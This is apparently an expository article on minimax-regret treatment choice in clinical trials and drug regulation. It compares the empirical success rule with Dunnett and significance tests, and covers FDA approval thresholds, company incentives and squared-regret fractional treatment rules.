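The best allocation of patients depends on the decision rule. RECOVERY's unequal split gives the lower maximum regret if doctors will follow the Dunnett rule, but an equal split does if they will follow the empirical success rule and choose the treatment with the best average outcome. Under the empirical success rule, comparisons between two drugs matter as much as comparisons with standard care. Six of the ten possible pairs of treatments don't involve standard care, and the unequal split makes those comparisons less precise.

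The difference is small in either case. With 1,500 patients, the unequal split raises the empirical success rule's maximum regret by about 5%, the same effect as enrolling around 130 fewer patients. The choice of decision rule matters far more. The Dunnett rule has a higher maximum regret with 6,000 patients than the empirical success rule has with 600, and it would need about 18,000 to match the empirical success rule with 1,500. In the real trial, 1,616 patients received lopinavir–ritonavir, over six times as many as in the example. If every arm had grown in proportion, maximum regret would be about 0.021 for the Dunnett rule and 0.006 for the empirical success rule.

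With two arms, the significance rule's maximum regret was about six times that of the empirical success rule. With five arms and 1,500 patients, the ratio is between three and four. Adding arms raises the empirical success rule's maximum regret proportionally more, because each inferior treatment could have the best average by luck. With 300 patients per arm, its maximum regret rises from about 0.007 with two arms to 0.0153 with five. In the worst state, one treatment is about 4 percentage points better than four equally inferior ones, and doctors miss it about 40% of the time. The significance rule's maximum regret rises from about 0.041 to 0.056, mostly because the critical value is higher.

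A trial with more treatments also needs more patients per arm to meet a given tolerance. Under the empirical success rule with an ε of 0.01, a two-arm trial needs 145 patients per arm (290 in total), while a five-arm trial needs about 700 per arm (about 3,500 in total).

### Bounds for any number of treatments

Exact calculation is even harder for outcomes other than success or failure, so designers may prefer a bound. Manski and Tetenov (2015) derived two bounds on the empirical success rule's maximum regret. In the formulas below, *L* is the number of arms, *n* is the number of patients in each arm, and *M* is the range of outcomes.

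The first bound extends the two-arm bound of 0.43*M*/√*n*. Doctors choose an inferior treatment only if its average is at least as good as that of the best treatment, and the two-arm bound limits the expected loss from each such mistake. Adding up the *L* − 1 possible mistakes gives

$$MR\;\le\;0.43\,(L-1)\,\frac{M}{\sqrt n}$$

This exaggerates the loss when there are many arms. Several inferior treatments may beat the best one in the same trial, but doctors can choose only one of them.

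The second bound avoids adding up the mistakes. If doctors choose a treatment that is truly worse than the best by some amount, the trial must have overestimated its relative performance by at least that amount. The loss therefore never exceeds the largest overestimate in the trial, *D*. Hoeffding's work implies that, for any positive number *c*,

$$E[D]\;\le\;\frac{\ln L}{c}+\frac{c\,M^2}{4n}$$

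The right-hand side is smallest at *c* = 2√(*n* ln *L*)/*M*, which gives

$$MR\;\le\;M\sqrt{\frac{\ln L}{n}}$$

The logarithm makes this bound grow slowly. Going from five arms to seven raises the first bound by half but the second by only 10%. A slightly sharper version of the second bound uses the fact that the best treatment cannot be overestimated relative to itself. Each bound is a constant times *M*/√*n*:

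| Number of arms | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bound | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.29 | 1.72 | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Second bound | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| Second bound, sharper version | 0.65 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.35 |

The first bound is tighter for two or three arms, and the second is tighter for four or more. Manski and Tetenov also proved that, for a given total number of patients, arms of equal size minimize both the first bound and the sharper version of the second.

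They applied the bounds to the blood-pressure trial by Materson and colleagues, which had seven arms with between 178 and 188 patients in each. With ε again 0.15 and *M* equal to 1, the sharper bound requires (1.348/0.15)² ≈ 81 patients per arm, less than half the number enrolled in each. The first bound would require 295 per arm, more than any arm had.

Even 81 patients per arm is probably far more than a tolerance of 0.15 requires. In the five-arm case with 300 patients each, the sharper bound is 0.069, four and a half times the 0.0153 that Manski and Tetenov found by simulation. A normal approximation for seven arms suggests that about five patients per arm would be enough. As with two arms, this makes 0.15 look too lax, because one drug could control blood pressure in 30 percentage points more patients than any of the others and doctors would still miss it nearly half the time. By the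 same approximation, the empirical success rule's maximum regret with the actual trial's 178 patients per arm would be about 0.024, while the bound guarantees only 0.10.

### The best rule for many treatments

When all arms are the same size, no decision rule has a lower maximum regret than the empirical success rule, however many treatments there are. This follows from work by Bahadur (1950), Bahadur and Goodman (1952) and Lehmann (1966). Masten (2023) brought that work into research on treatment choice in *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments*.

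The proof begins with symmetric rules, under which swapping the names of two treatments swaps the doctors' choices. Suppose doctors know the five true death rates but not which treatment has which. For any two treatments, the data are at least as probable if the one with the better results has the lower true death rate. Choosing the treatment with the best average outcome, as the empirical success rule does, therefore minimizes the expected loss averaged over all the ways of matching death rates to treatments. A symmetric rule has the same expected loss under every matching, so the empirical success rule has the lowest expected loss of all symmetric rules in every state.

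The last step covers rules that favour particular treatments, such as standard care. Randomly shuffling the treatment names before applying such a rule makes it symmetric. The shuffled rule's regret in each state is an average of the original rule's regrets over several states, so its maximum regret cannot be higher. If the original rule had a lower maximum regret than the empirical success rule, the shuffled rule would too, which the first part of the proof excludes.

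The argument works for any loss that depends on the treatments' true performance, not their names, and is never lower for a worse treatment. Regret and a plain count of errors both qualify. With equal arms, a doctor who wants to pick the best treatment as often as possible should therefore use the same symmetric rule as one who wants to minimize expected regret. The Dunnett rule comes from capping one kind of error, the false claim that a drug differs from standard care, rather than from counting errors as such.

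Masten also extended Hirano and Porter's large-sample theorem from two treatments to any finite number, but only for arms of roughly equal size. For unequal arms, even with two treatments, he reports that nobody has found the exact minimax-regret rule for small samples, and he calculates that the empirical success rule can do badly. Its maximum regret is 0.125 with one patient on each treatment, but adding 19 patients to one of the treatments raises it to 0.192. If the single patient on the other treatment recovers, that treatment has a 100% success rate, which beats the larger group unless all 20 succeed. If the true success rates are 47% for the treatment given to one patient and 92% for the other, doctors following the rule choose the worse treatment about 43% of the time.

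Doctors can reduce this problem by pulling each arm's average towards 50%, with a stronger pull for smaller arms. One such rule in Masten's calculations treats a single success as a rate of 75% and a single failure as 25%. Its maximum regret is 0.111 with 1 patient in one arm and 20 in the other. Improving the trial's design helps more. With six patients split five to one, the empirical success rule has a maximum regret of 0.143, and an equal split halves that to 0.071. RECOVERY's ratio of two to one is milder, which is why the loss is only about 5%.

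*A Note on Minimax Regret Rules with Multiple Treatments in Finite Samples* (2025) confirms the result for equal arms by a different method, extending Stoye's game between the decision maker and Nature to any finite number of treatments. It also shows that when each patient is randomized separately, so that the arms may end up unequal, the natural extension of Stoye's two-treatment rule, which adds successes and subtracts failures, is not necessarily minimax-regret with three or more treatments. The paper derives the correct rule only for a few very small trials, such as one with two patients and three treatments.

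### Adding a treatment can change the choice

With several options, Chernoff's objection that the ranking of two can depend on a third also becomes relevant again. Suppose doctors must give everyone the same treatment, and welfare depends on which of two states is true. They first consider only treatments *a* and *b*, and then *c* becomes available.

| Treatment | Welfare in state 1 | Welfare in state 2 | Maximum regret, *a* and *b* only | Maximum regret, all three |
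|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| *b* | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| *c* | 0 | 12 | not available | 10 |

Without *c*, the doctors choose *a* because its maximum regret is 5, in state 2, while that of *b* is 6, in state 1. Adding *c* raises the best attainable welfare in state 2 from 5 to 12, so the regret of both *a* and *b* in that state goes up by 7. The maximum regret is now 12 for *a* and 7 for *b*, so the doctors switch to *b*, although nobody gets *c*.

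Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, quotes Chernoff, who felt in 1954 that an "undesirable strategy" should not influence the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Manski replies that Chernoff reported an intuition without giving a reason for it, and never showed that the criterion lowers anyone's welfare. In his view, advice should "promote welfare maximization in the choice problem the decision maker actually faces". A farmer deciding what to plant wants to do well with the crops on offer, and has no reason to care whether the choice is consistent with one made from a different list. Manski goes further and argues that the only compelling requirement under uncertainty is to avoid inadmissible options, and *a*, *b* and *c* are all admissible.

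This is a good reply when the list of options is fixed, but a weaker one when the list is open to dispute or someone else controls it. A manufacturer could move doctors from *a* to *b* by getting *c* licensed, even if no patient ever took *c*. Doctors would also have to decide whether an expensive or scarce drug counts as available, and their choice between two cheap drugs could depend on the answer.

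The reversal in the table also depends on giving everyone the same treatment. If doctors can split patients between treatments, giving 40% of them *a* and 60% *c* yields an average welfare of 4 in state 1 and 7.2 in state 2. That is as good as *b* in state 1 and better in state 2, so they have no reason to use *b*. But splitting does not always remove the problem. Suppose instead that *a* yields 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while *b* yields 8 in both. The minimax-regret split gives *a* to 20% of patients. Adding a treatment that yields 0 in state 1 and 9 in state 2 would lower that share to 10%, even though no patient would get the new treatment.

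Some statisticians have tried to repair the criterion. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight properties that a rational criterion should have and noted that none of the usual criteria has them all. An iterated form of minimax regret has all eight, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions, which Nordbrock showed by example are necessary.

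The objection has little force in a trial with equal arms and no restrictions on the state space. The minimax-regret rule there is the empirical success rule, so removing a treatment that did not have the best average leaves the doctors' choice unchanged. The Dunnett rule lacks this property because its critical value depends on the number of drugs in the trial. Suppose drug A's observed mortality is 7.5 points below that of standard care, with the same standard error as in the example with 1,500 patients. If A is the only drug under test, the difference is significant and doctors adopt it. The same difference is not significant if the trial also includes three other drugs that all fail, so doctors keep standard care.

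## Drug approval: when one kind of error is held to be worse

Dunnett's test, like the other significance tests in these cases, favours standard care, but the regret calculations have given equal weight to a life lost by adopting a bad treatment and a life lost by refusing a good one. Drug regulators also favour standard care. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects statistically significant evidence of benefit, so a drug that did only slightly better than standard care in its trials stays off the market. Some defenders of this practice argue that the harm from a bad drug is worse than the loss of a good one, which changes the welfare function. Others point to incentives, because the standard of proof affects which drugs companies bring to trial.

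### The weight implied by a 5% test

In his 2012 paper, Tetenov multiplied the regret from wrong adoption by a weight *K* and left the regret from wrong refusal as it was. The decision maker then tries to make the larger of the two maxima as small as possible. In the normal model, raising the threshold *c* lowers the first and raises the second, so the best threshold is the one that makes them equal. With *t* for the size of the effect in standard errors, the condition is

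$$K\,\max_{t>0}\;t\,\Phi(-c-t)\;=\;\max_{t>0}\;t\,\Phi(c-t)$$

For a one-sided 5% test, *c* is 1.645. The maximum on the left is 0.0082 and the one on the right is 0.837, so *K* is about 102. The test is the best rule only for someone who thinks a given loss from a wrong adoption 102 times as bad as the same loss from a wrong refusal. Other levels have these weights:

| One-sided test level | Maximum regret, wrong adoption | Maximum regret, wrong refusal | Implied weight *K* |
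|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (empirical success rule) | 0.170*s* | 0.170*s* | 1 |
| 34% | 0.094*s* | 0.28*s* | 3 |
| 10% | 0.019*s* | 0.64*s* | 34 |
| 5% | 0.0082*s* | 0.837*s* | 102 |
| 2.5% (a two-sided 5% test) | 0.0037*s* | 1.026*s* | 280 |
| 1% | 0.0013*s* | 1.26*s* | 970 |

Someone who only counts errors needs a much smaller weight, which Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, gives as 19 for a 5% test and 99 for a 1% test. The worst case is then a near-tie, where a 5% test leads to wrong adoption 5% of the time and wrong refusal 95% of the time, a ratio of 19. At the two peaks of regret, wrong refusal is 29 times as likely as wrong adoption (57% against 2%) and does 3.5 times as much harm, so the ratio of regrets is about 102.

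A weight of 3, which might describe someone who strongly dislikes losses, leads to a 34% test. In the blood-pressure trial with 100 patients, this person would adopt the new drug if it lowered pressure by at least 0.8 mmHg more than the old one, while the 5% test requires a difference of at least 3.3 mmHg.

These weights assume that the effect can take any value. With fewer possible states, a smaller weight may be enough. In Manski's cancer example, which has only two states, a test with the conventional error rates of 5% and 20% has a lower maximum regret than one with the rates reversed if *K* is above 6.

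### Reasons to give harm more weight

One defence of placing the burden of proof on a new treatment is that doctors already know how well standard care works. Manski and Tetenov accept that this can be reasonable when standard care is known to give good results. But this knowledge alone does not justify a significance test, because when the two kinds of error are weighted equally, the best threshold is zero even for a decision maker who knows exactly how the standard treatment performs. Regret depends on the difference between the two treatments, so refusing a drug that would save five more patients in 100 means five more deaths per 100 patients, however good the old drug is.

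Knowing how well the standard treatment works could matter in two other ways. A decision maker who dislikes risk might prefer a known result to an uncertain one, but Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, reports that the usual ways of including risk aversion in welfare do not easily lead to tests at conventional levels. A good standard treatment is also harder to beat, which could justify a sceptical prior about the new one. Manski and Tetenov reply that it would be unethical to enrol patients in a trial of a treatment expected to be worse, so neither treatment should be favoured before the trial. That reply is persuasive for a trial that doctors set up to settle a question of their own, but less so for drug companies, whose private expectations the regulator cannot check.

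Another defence is the medical principle of doing no harm. If it means only that a loss caused by a new drug counts more than an equal loss from withholding one, it amounts to a weight *K*, and few people would choose one near 102. The principle may instead concern individual patients. Suppose a drug lowers mortality from 25% to 20%. It might save 5 patients in 100 and harm none, or it might save 25 and kill 20 others who would have lived. Someone who counts a death caused by the drug as twice as bad as one it could have prevented would approve it in the first case and refuse it in the second. Comparing death rates in a trial can't distinguish the two cases, because no patient receives both treatments. Enrolling more patients doesn't remove this uncertainty, so a stricter significance test doesn't help.

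Irreversibility would also justify giving wrong approvals more weight if they lasted longer than wrong refusals. If each mistake does the same damage per year until someone corrects it, *K* is the ratio of the two durations. To justify a 5% test in this way, a wrong approval would have to last 102 years for every year a wrong refusal lasted.

It isn't clear whether a wrong approval or a wrong refusal lasts longer. In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval*, Manski treats approval as a choice repeated for each new group of patients. He notes that trials usually run for a limited time and measure surrogate outcomes, early signs that stand in for the results patients care about. Some harms will therefore show up only after approval, when doctors may no longer be willing to assign patients to the old treatment at random. But a regulator can withdraw an approved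 drug, while a company whose drug was refused may never pay for another trial. A one-off cost of switching treatments, which matters more in online experiments, justifies a threshold above zero, but not one that rises with the standard error.

### Thresholds based on the burden of disease

A regulator could set the test level according to the severity of the disease instead of using one level for every drug. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Montazerhodjat and Lo chose thresholds to minimize the expected loss from approval decisions, weighting the two errors by American data on the burden of disease. Their one-sided threshold for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective therapy, was 27.9%, compared with the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was below 2.5%. In the regret model, a 27.9% test corresponds to a weight of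 only about 5.

A simplified version shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a drug either has no effect or has an effect of *d* standard errors, and the probability that it works is *p*. Write *L*₁ for the loss from approving a useless drug and *L*₂ for the loss from refusing an effective one. Expected loss is lowest if the regulator approves the drug when the estimate, in standard errors, exceeds

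$$c=\frac d2+\frac1d\,\ln\frac{(1-p)\,L_1}{p\,L_2}$$

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) takes two loss ratios from a later version of this research. For a severe disease, refusing an effective drug is counted as 10 times as bad as approving a useless one; for a mild disease, it is only four sevenths as bad. If a trial has 90% power at the 2.5% level (*d* ≈ 3.24) and the drug is as likely to work as not, the formula gives a test level of about 18% for the severe disease and 4% for the mild one.

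Patients may agree with this ordering. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* suggests that people with a serious, fast-moving illness and no good treatment may accept more uncertainty for earlier access, while those with milder illnesses may prefer to wait.

But the result depends heavily on *p*. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, the best level for the severe disease falls from 18% to about 3%. The regulator also cannot treat *p* as fixed, because a looser standard may encourage companies to submit drugs they would otherwise have abandoned.

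### Companies that know more than the regulator

Bates and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trial that costs $10 million and a test that passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If there were 20 useless drugs for every effective one and every drug went to trial, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

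In his 2014 paper, Tetenov used this reasoning to derive a test level. The regulator commits to a test in advance. A company that knows its drug's true effect then decides whether to pay *C* for a trial, in the hope of gaining *B* from approval. It runs the trial only if the probability of approval is at least *C*/*B*. A drug with no effect passes a one-sided test with a probability equal to the test's level, and a harmful drug passes less often. If the regulator sets

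$$\alpha=\frac CB$$

then companies with harmful drugs would lose money on a trial and stay away, while those with beneficial drugs can expect a profit.

This is the best test by the maximin criterion. The regulator's average result is never worse than zero, and no rule can guarantee more, because a drug with no effect yields zero whatever the regulator does. A looser test would make it profitable to submit some harmful drugs, while a stricter one would keep out some good drugs without improving safety. Maximin leads to a usable rule here because harmful drugs never reach a trial, whereas in the earlier choice between two drugs it led the health service to ignore the trial.

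The test deters companies with bad drugs from applying, and the regulator must keep to it even when that seems wasteful. If all those companies stay away, every drug that reaches the regulator is good, and the regulator would do best to approve each one whatever its trial showed. But if it did, companies with bad drugs would start applying.

The argument fails if maximum regret replaces maximin. Under the empirical success rule, regret from wrong adoption is highest for a harmful drug with a 23% chance of approval. The maker of such a drug will still run a trial if it costs less than 23% of the gain from approval. The rule's maximum regret is therefore still 0.170*s*, and any stricter threshold raises it. Maximum regret is calculated for one drug at a time, so it does not reflect how many bad drugs companies submit. Under a 5% test, the total losses from the two kinds of error would be equal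 if there were 102 harmful drugs for every beneficial one, all with their worst-case effects.

Tetenov thinks a regulator has reason to fear such numbers, because good ideas are scarce and almost anyone can produce bad ones. He proves that a regulator with a prior over the drugs companies might submit should always set the test level above *C*/*B*, but that the best level approaches *C*/*B* as the share of bad drugs approaches 100%.

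In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), Tetenov estimated the deterrent level at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the last stage before approval. He explained in his 2017 lecture that he divided $119.2 million in trial costs by $802 million in profits. Lacking data on individual drugs, he used the average research cost of an approved drug in place of its profits, citing evidence that the two were about equal. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times the average, which lowers the level to 2.7%. By these estimates, a 5% test is stricter than necessary for an average drug but too loose for one in the top tenth.

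Companies are rarely certain whether a drug works, but Tetenov shows that the same test still deters trials that would be bad for patients on average, if the estimates are normally distributed and profits do not rise faster and faster with quality. The condition on profits may well fail for drugs. In his counterexample, approval is worth nothing to the company if the drug is harmful, 1 if it has no effect and 10 if it is beneficial, and a trial costs 0.5. The deterrent level is then 50%. A company that thinks its drug has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being beneficial still expects a profit of 0.34 from the trial, because a beneficial drug would be so profitable, while the regulator expects a loss.

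This defence of testing applies only to decisions that influence what others submit. The surgeons who read the results of MSLT-II were choosing between two established options, and a stricter test by them would not have kept any bad treatment out of the trial. Manski and Tetenov argue for treating both options equally only in trials of carefully chosen treatments that report every outcome relevant to patients and involve no financial conflict of interest. Most applications for drug approval do involve such a conflict.

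### Deterrence under American rules

Bates and colleagues report that, as of April 2024, the FDA typically expected two trials with significant results in the right direction, or one strong trial with supporting evidence. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, give a similar account, with a p-value below 0.05 in each of two trials or below 0.005 in a single large one. The agency has a good deal of discretion and can grant accelerated approval on weaker evidence from surrogate outcomes.

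If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each of two trials, it has a 0.0625% chance, or 1 in 1,600, of passing both. Under the normal model with two equally precise trials, the maximum regret from wrongly refusing a drug is about 31,000 times the maximum regret from wrongly approving one. Requiring a drug to pass both trials is not the best rule under any weighting of the two errors, because the regulator would err less often by pooling the trials and applying a single threshold.

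As a deterrent, the requirement looks more reasonable. Bates and colleagues calculated what a company could expect to earn by testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the rules, if the final trials cost $50 million in total:

| Profit if approved | Approval chance at which a placebo breaks even | Two significant trials (0.0625% chance) | One trial at the 1% level (0.5% chance) | Either of two trials significant (4.9% chance) |
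|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | −$49 million | −$45 million | −$1 million |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | −$44 million | $0 | $444 million |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | $13 million | $450 million | $4.9 billion |

Requiring two trials deters companies from seeking approval for placebos in all but the most profitable markets. The loosest version of the approval standard is more lenient than the FDA's normal practice, but the agency did approve aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after only one of two trials had a statistically significant result. Bates and colleagues worry that significance thresholds as high as 30%, which the disease-burden research supports for some diseases, would encourage companies to seek approval for many unpromising drugs.

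Their figures probably overstate the temptation. They assumed a low trial cost because a company testing a placebo would want a small, cheap trial, but some estimates of the average Phase III cost exceed $250 million. They also acknowledge that lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs discourage such attempts.

Hossain and colleagues also count the good drugs that companies never submit, and let each company choose the size of its trial. In their model there is a critical level below which no company with a bad drug applies, so a stricter test would only lose good drugs. Using public data on costs and revenues, they put this level near 5% for drugs with roughly the median revenue in their class, and between 10% and 20% for a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion. The cancer drug figure is probably too high, because their fixed costs include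 earlier research, which a company that has already paid for it will ignore when deciding whether to run the final trial. The level would be 1% if the trials cost $50 million, the figure Bates and colleagues use, and all $5 billion were profit.

Incentives also give a reason to adjust for multiple tests, whereas the regret analysis of RECOVERY gave none. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2026), Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus apply Tetenov's reasoning to a company that tests several drugs, or one drug in several groups of patients. If the study costs the same regardless of the number of tests, each extra test adds a chance of approval at no extra cost, and the regulator should divide the test level by the number of tests. If costs rise in proportion, no adjustment is necessary. Actual trial costs fall in between. Where 5% is right for a single test, they calculate a level of 3.2%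 for each of two tests and 2.6% for each of three, while a standard correction gives 2.5% and 1.7%. RECOVERY's investigators were not seeking approval for their own product, so this argument gives little support to their use of Dunnett's test.

Setting the right level for each drug requires a forecast of its profits, which the company can make better than the regulator. Bates and colleagues propose that the regulator instead limit how much a company may earn, based on the strength of its evidence. The limit would be the cost of the trial multiplied by an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the drug is useless. The company chooses the e-value before the trial, but whichever it picks, a useless drug cannot earn more than the trial cost on average. A company with a good drug can choose an e-value that is likely to be high. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive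 experimentation* (2026) likewise has the regulator decide how widely a company may market a drug, instead of only approving or refusing it. The FDA has no power over drug companies' profits or prices.

The FDA has published draft guidance on Bayesian methods in clinical trials. According to *considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026), the guidance presents the prior as information from before the study, not as subjective belief. A regulator can learn something about a drug's chances from earlier studies of it, but not which other drugs companies would submit if the standard changed.

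## 100 successes against 99 failures: beyond average regret

A regulator who weights harm more heavily than missed benefit still averages each rule's losses over repeated samples. Kitagawa and colleagues question this averaging. In their example, a planner tries a treatment on 199 people and counts each success as +1 and each failure as −1, while the status quo is worth zero. There are 100 successes and 99 failures, so the average outcome is about 0.005. A planner following the empirical success rule therefore treats the whole population. If one of the successes had been a failure, the average would be about −0.005 and the planner would treat nobody.

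A near-tie in the sample doesn't guarantee a near-tie in the population. The standard error is about 0.07, so the true average could easily be 0.1 or -0.1. A planner who treats everyone or no one bears the whole loss if the choice is wrong.

### The same expected regret from different risks

A 1% chance of losing 1.0 and a 50% chance of losing 0.02 have the same expected regret, 0.01. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends expected regret as a measure of inductive risk, the philosophers' term for the risk of acting on a mistaken hypothesis. A health service making hundreds of similar choices can reasonably be indifferent between the two prospects, since its losses will roughly average out. A government making one choice for a whole country may prefer the 50% chance of the smaller loss if it could absorb a loss of 0.02 but a loss of 1.0 would be a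 disaster.

Kitagawa and colleagues suggest averaging the square of regret instead. The two prospects then score 0.01 and 0.0002, so the small chance of a large loss counts as 50 times worse. In any state, this *mean square regret* has two parts:

$$E[\text{regret}^2]=\bigl(E[\text{regret}]\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\text{regret})$$

The variance here measures how much the population's average welfare depends on which sample the trial happens to draw, not how much outcomes differ between patients. Inequality between patients is a separate concern, and reducing it can lower mean welfare. In a simulation from *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026), a rule designed to protect the bottom quarter of outcomes lowers mean welfare from 2.73 to 2.18.

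### Treating a fraction of the population

Once regret is squared, it can be better to treat only some people. Suppose the effect is either +*a* or −*a*, and after seeing the data the planner gives +*a* a probability of *p*. If the planner treats a fraction δ of the population, regret is *a*(1 − δ) when the treatment works and *a*δ when it does harm. Ordinary expected regret is

$$a\,\bigl[p(1-\delta)+(1-p)\,\delta\bigr]$$

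This is a straight line in δ, so the best choice is to treat everyone or no one, except when *p* is exactly one half. Expected squared regret is

$$a^2\bigl[p(1-\delta)^2+(1-p)\,\delta^2\bigr]$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives δ = *p*, so if there is a 70% chance that the treatment works, the planner should treat 70% of the population.

In the normal model, with an estimate *x*, a standard error *s* and equal prior probabilities for the two states, the ratio of the densities is again exp(2*ax*/*s*²). The fraction to treat is therefore

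$$\delta(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2ax/s^2}}$$

We still need to choose *a*. In the proof for ordinary regret, every symmetric pair of states led to the same rule, but here the rule changes with *a*. Kitagawa and colleagues find that the hardest pair for the planner is at *a* ≈ 1.23*s*. The resulting rule treats a fraction 1/(1 + exp(−2.46*x*/*s*)). Its mean square regret is highest at exactly those two states, so by the same argument as before, no other rule can have a lower maximum.

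With 100 successes and 99 failures, that is 54% of the population. If one outcome switches, it drops to 46%.

Squaring also changes which rules are worth considering. Take any all-or-nothing rule that errs with probability ρ in some state, and always give a small fraction λ of people the other option. Mean square regret in that state, as a multiple of the squared effect, changes from ρ to

$$(1-\rho)\lambda^2+\rho(1-\lambda)^2=\rho-2\rho\lambda+\lambda^2$$

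This is an improvement whenever λ is below 2ρ. If the effect lies within known limits, the error probability of a threshold rule never falls to zero, so a small enough λ improves the rule at every nonzero effect. Therefore all threshold rules, which Karlin and Rubin showed to be the only rules worth considering for ordinary regret, are inadmissible for squared regret.

### What the hedge costs

In the simulation mentioned earlier, with a true effect and a standard error both equal to 1, the planner lost the full effect of 1 in about 16% of trials under the empirical success rule and nothing in the rest. Under the fractional rule, the loss exceeded 0.95 in only 1.4% of trials. The fractional rule lowered mean square regret from 0.159 to 0.113 but raised mean regret from 0.159 to 0.209. Misleading samples were equally common under both rules, but the fractional rule reduced the average loss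 from 1 to about 0.73 in the 16% of trials where the estimate had the wrong sign, and raised it from zero to about 0.11 in the other 84%.

The worst cases over all effects show the same trade:

| Rule | Maximum expected regret | Maximum root mean square regret |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical success rule | 0.170*s* | 0.407*s* |
| Fractional rule | 0.21*s* | 0.346*s* |
| One-sided 5% test | 0.837*s* | 1.202*s* |

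The empirical success rule needs 38% more data to match the fractional rule on squared regret, while the fractional rule needs about 50% more to match the empirical success rule on ordinary regret. Significance testing does badly on both measures. The 5% test needs 12 times as much data as the best rule for squared regret, and 24 times as much for ordinary regret.

The case for squaring in particular is weaker than the case for disliking large losses. Kitagawa and colleagues draw on axioms by the economist Takashi Hayashi, under which any power above one represents aversion to regret. The choice of power changes the best fraction to treat. If the treatment has a 90% chance of working in the two-state problem, that fraction is 90% when regret is squared, 75% when it is cubed and 99% when it is raised to the power of 1.5.

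Kitagawa and colleagues also propose reporting the fraction instead of a p-value as a measure of the strength of evidence. The Wuhan trial of lopinavir–ritonavir shows a drawback. Its estimate was about one standard error above zero, so the formula gives 92%. That sounds like strong evidence, but the drugs later turned out not to reduce deaths. The figure is the probability of benefit for someone who believed beforehand that the drugs either saved or killed about 7 patients in 100, which hardly anyone did. For the doctor described earlier, who expected an effect within a few points of zero, the probability was about 63%. A Bayesian with that doctor's prior who minimizes squared regret would treat about 73% of patients, because squared regret gives large effects extra weight, in proportion to their square.

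### When splitting is feasible or fair

Doctors can give a drug to 54% of patients, but a government must either build a bridge or not. Dividing the population reduces the size of the loss, but tossing a weighted coin to decide for everyone doesn't. With the coin, the whole population bears either the full loss or none, so mean square regret is the squared effect times the probability of error, which is again linear in that probability.

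Splitting also gives similar people different treatments. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that a policy maker may refuse to split because of inconvenience or concerns about fairness after the event. A lottery gives everyone the same chance beforehand, which may satisfy some critics. But a patient who lost the lottery and did badly could fairly object if the planner thought the other treatment was 92% likely to be better. The objection is weaker at 54%, because the planner hardly knows which treatment is better.

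In return, a randomized split produces more data. If British hospitals had acted on the Wuhan result by randomly assigning 92% of patients to lopinavir–ritonavir and 8% to standard care, they would have run a trial, though an inefficient one. Kitagawa and colleagues count this as an extra benefit because their criterion does not include the value of learning.

### Quantiles of welfare across samples

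Manski and Tetenov also see no compelling reason to look only at averages. They start from a weaker requirement, that a decision maker should respect *stochastic dominance*. One rule dominates another if, in every state, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of welfare, and a higher chance for some level in some state. For all-or-nothing choices between two treatments, this requirement eliminates exactly the same rules as comparing averages does, because welfare has only two possible values in each state and the error probability determines its whole distribution. When the planner can split the population and the data are continuous, as in the normal model, Manski and Tetenov show that the planner need only consider rules under which the treated fraction never falls as the estimate rises. The fractional rule for squared regret is one of these.

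To choose among the remaining rules, they examine quantiles of welfare. The 5% quantile is roughly the level that welfare falls below in 5% of samples, and banks use similar figures to describe their risk of large losses. For an all-or-nothing rule, the regret at quantile λ is the full error magnitude if the error probability is λ or more, and zero otherwise. For rules P and Q from the first drug example, this regret depends heavily on λ. P errs 10% of the time in both states, while Q errs 4% of the time where the error magnitude is 0.10 and 40% of the time where it is 0.01.

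| Quantile λ | Maximum quantile regret, rule P | Maximum quantile regret, rule Q |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

This criterion can rank decision rules in the opposite order from squared regret. At the 5% quantile, it ignores a 1% chance of losing 1.0 but fully counts a 50% chance of losing 0.02. Someone worried about rare disasters would need a very low λ.

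In the normal model with λ = 5%, the empirical success rule has a maximum quantile regret of 1.645*s*, the largest effect that it misses at least 5% of the time. The one-sided 5% test has twice that, 3.29*s*, so it needs four times as many patients to do as well, compared with 24 times under average regret. The zero threshold is still the best, but the penalty for using a significance test depends heavily on whether regret is averaged.

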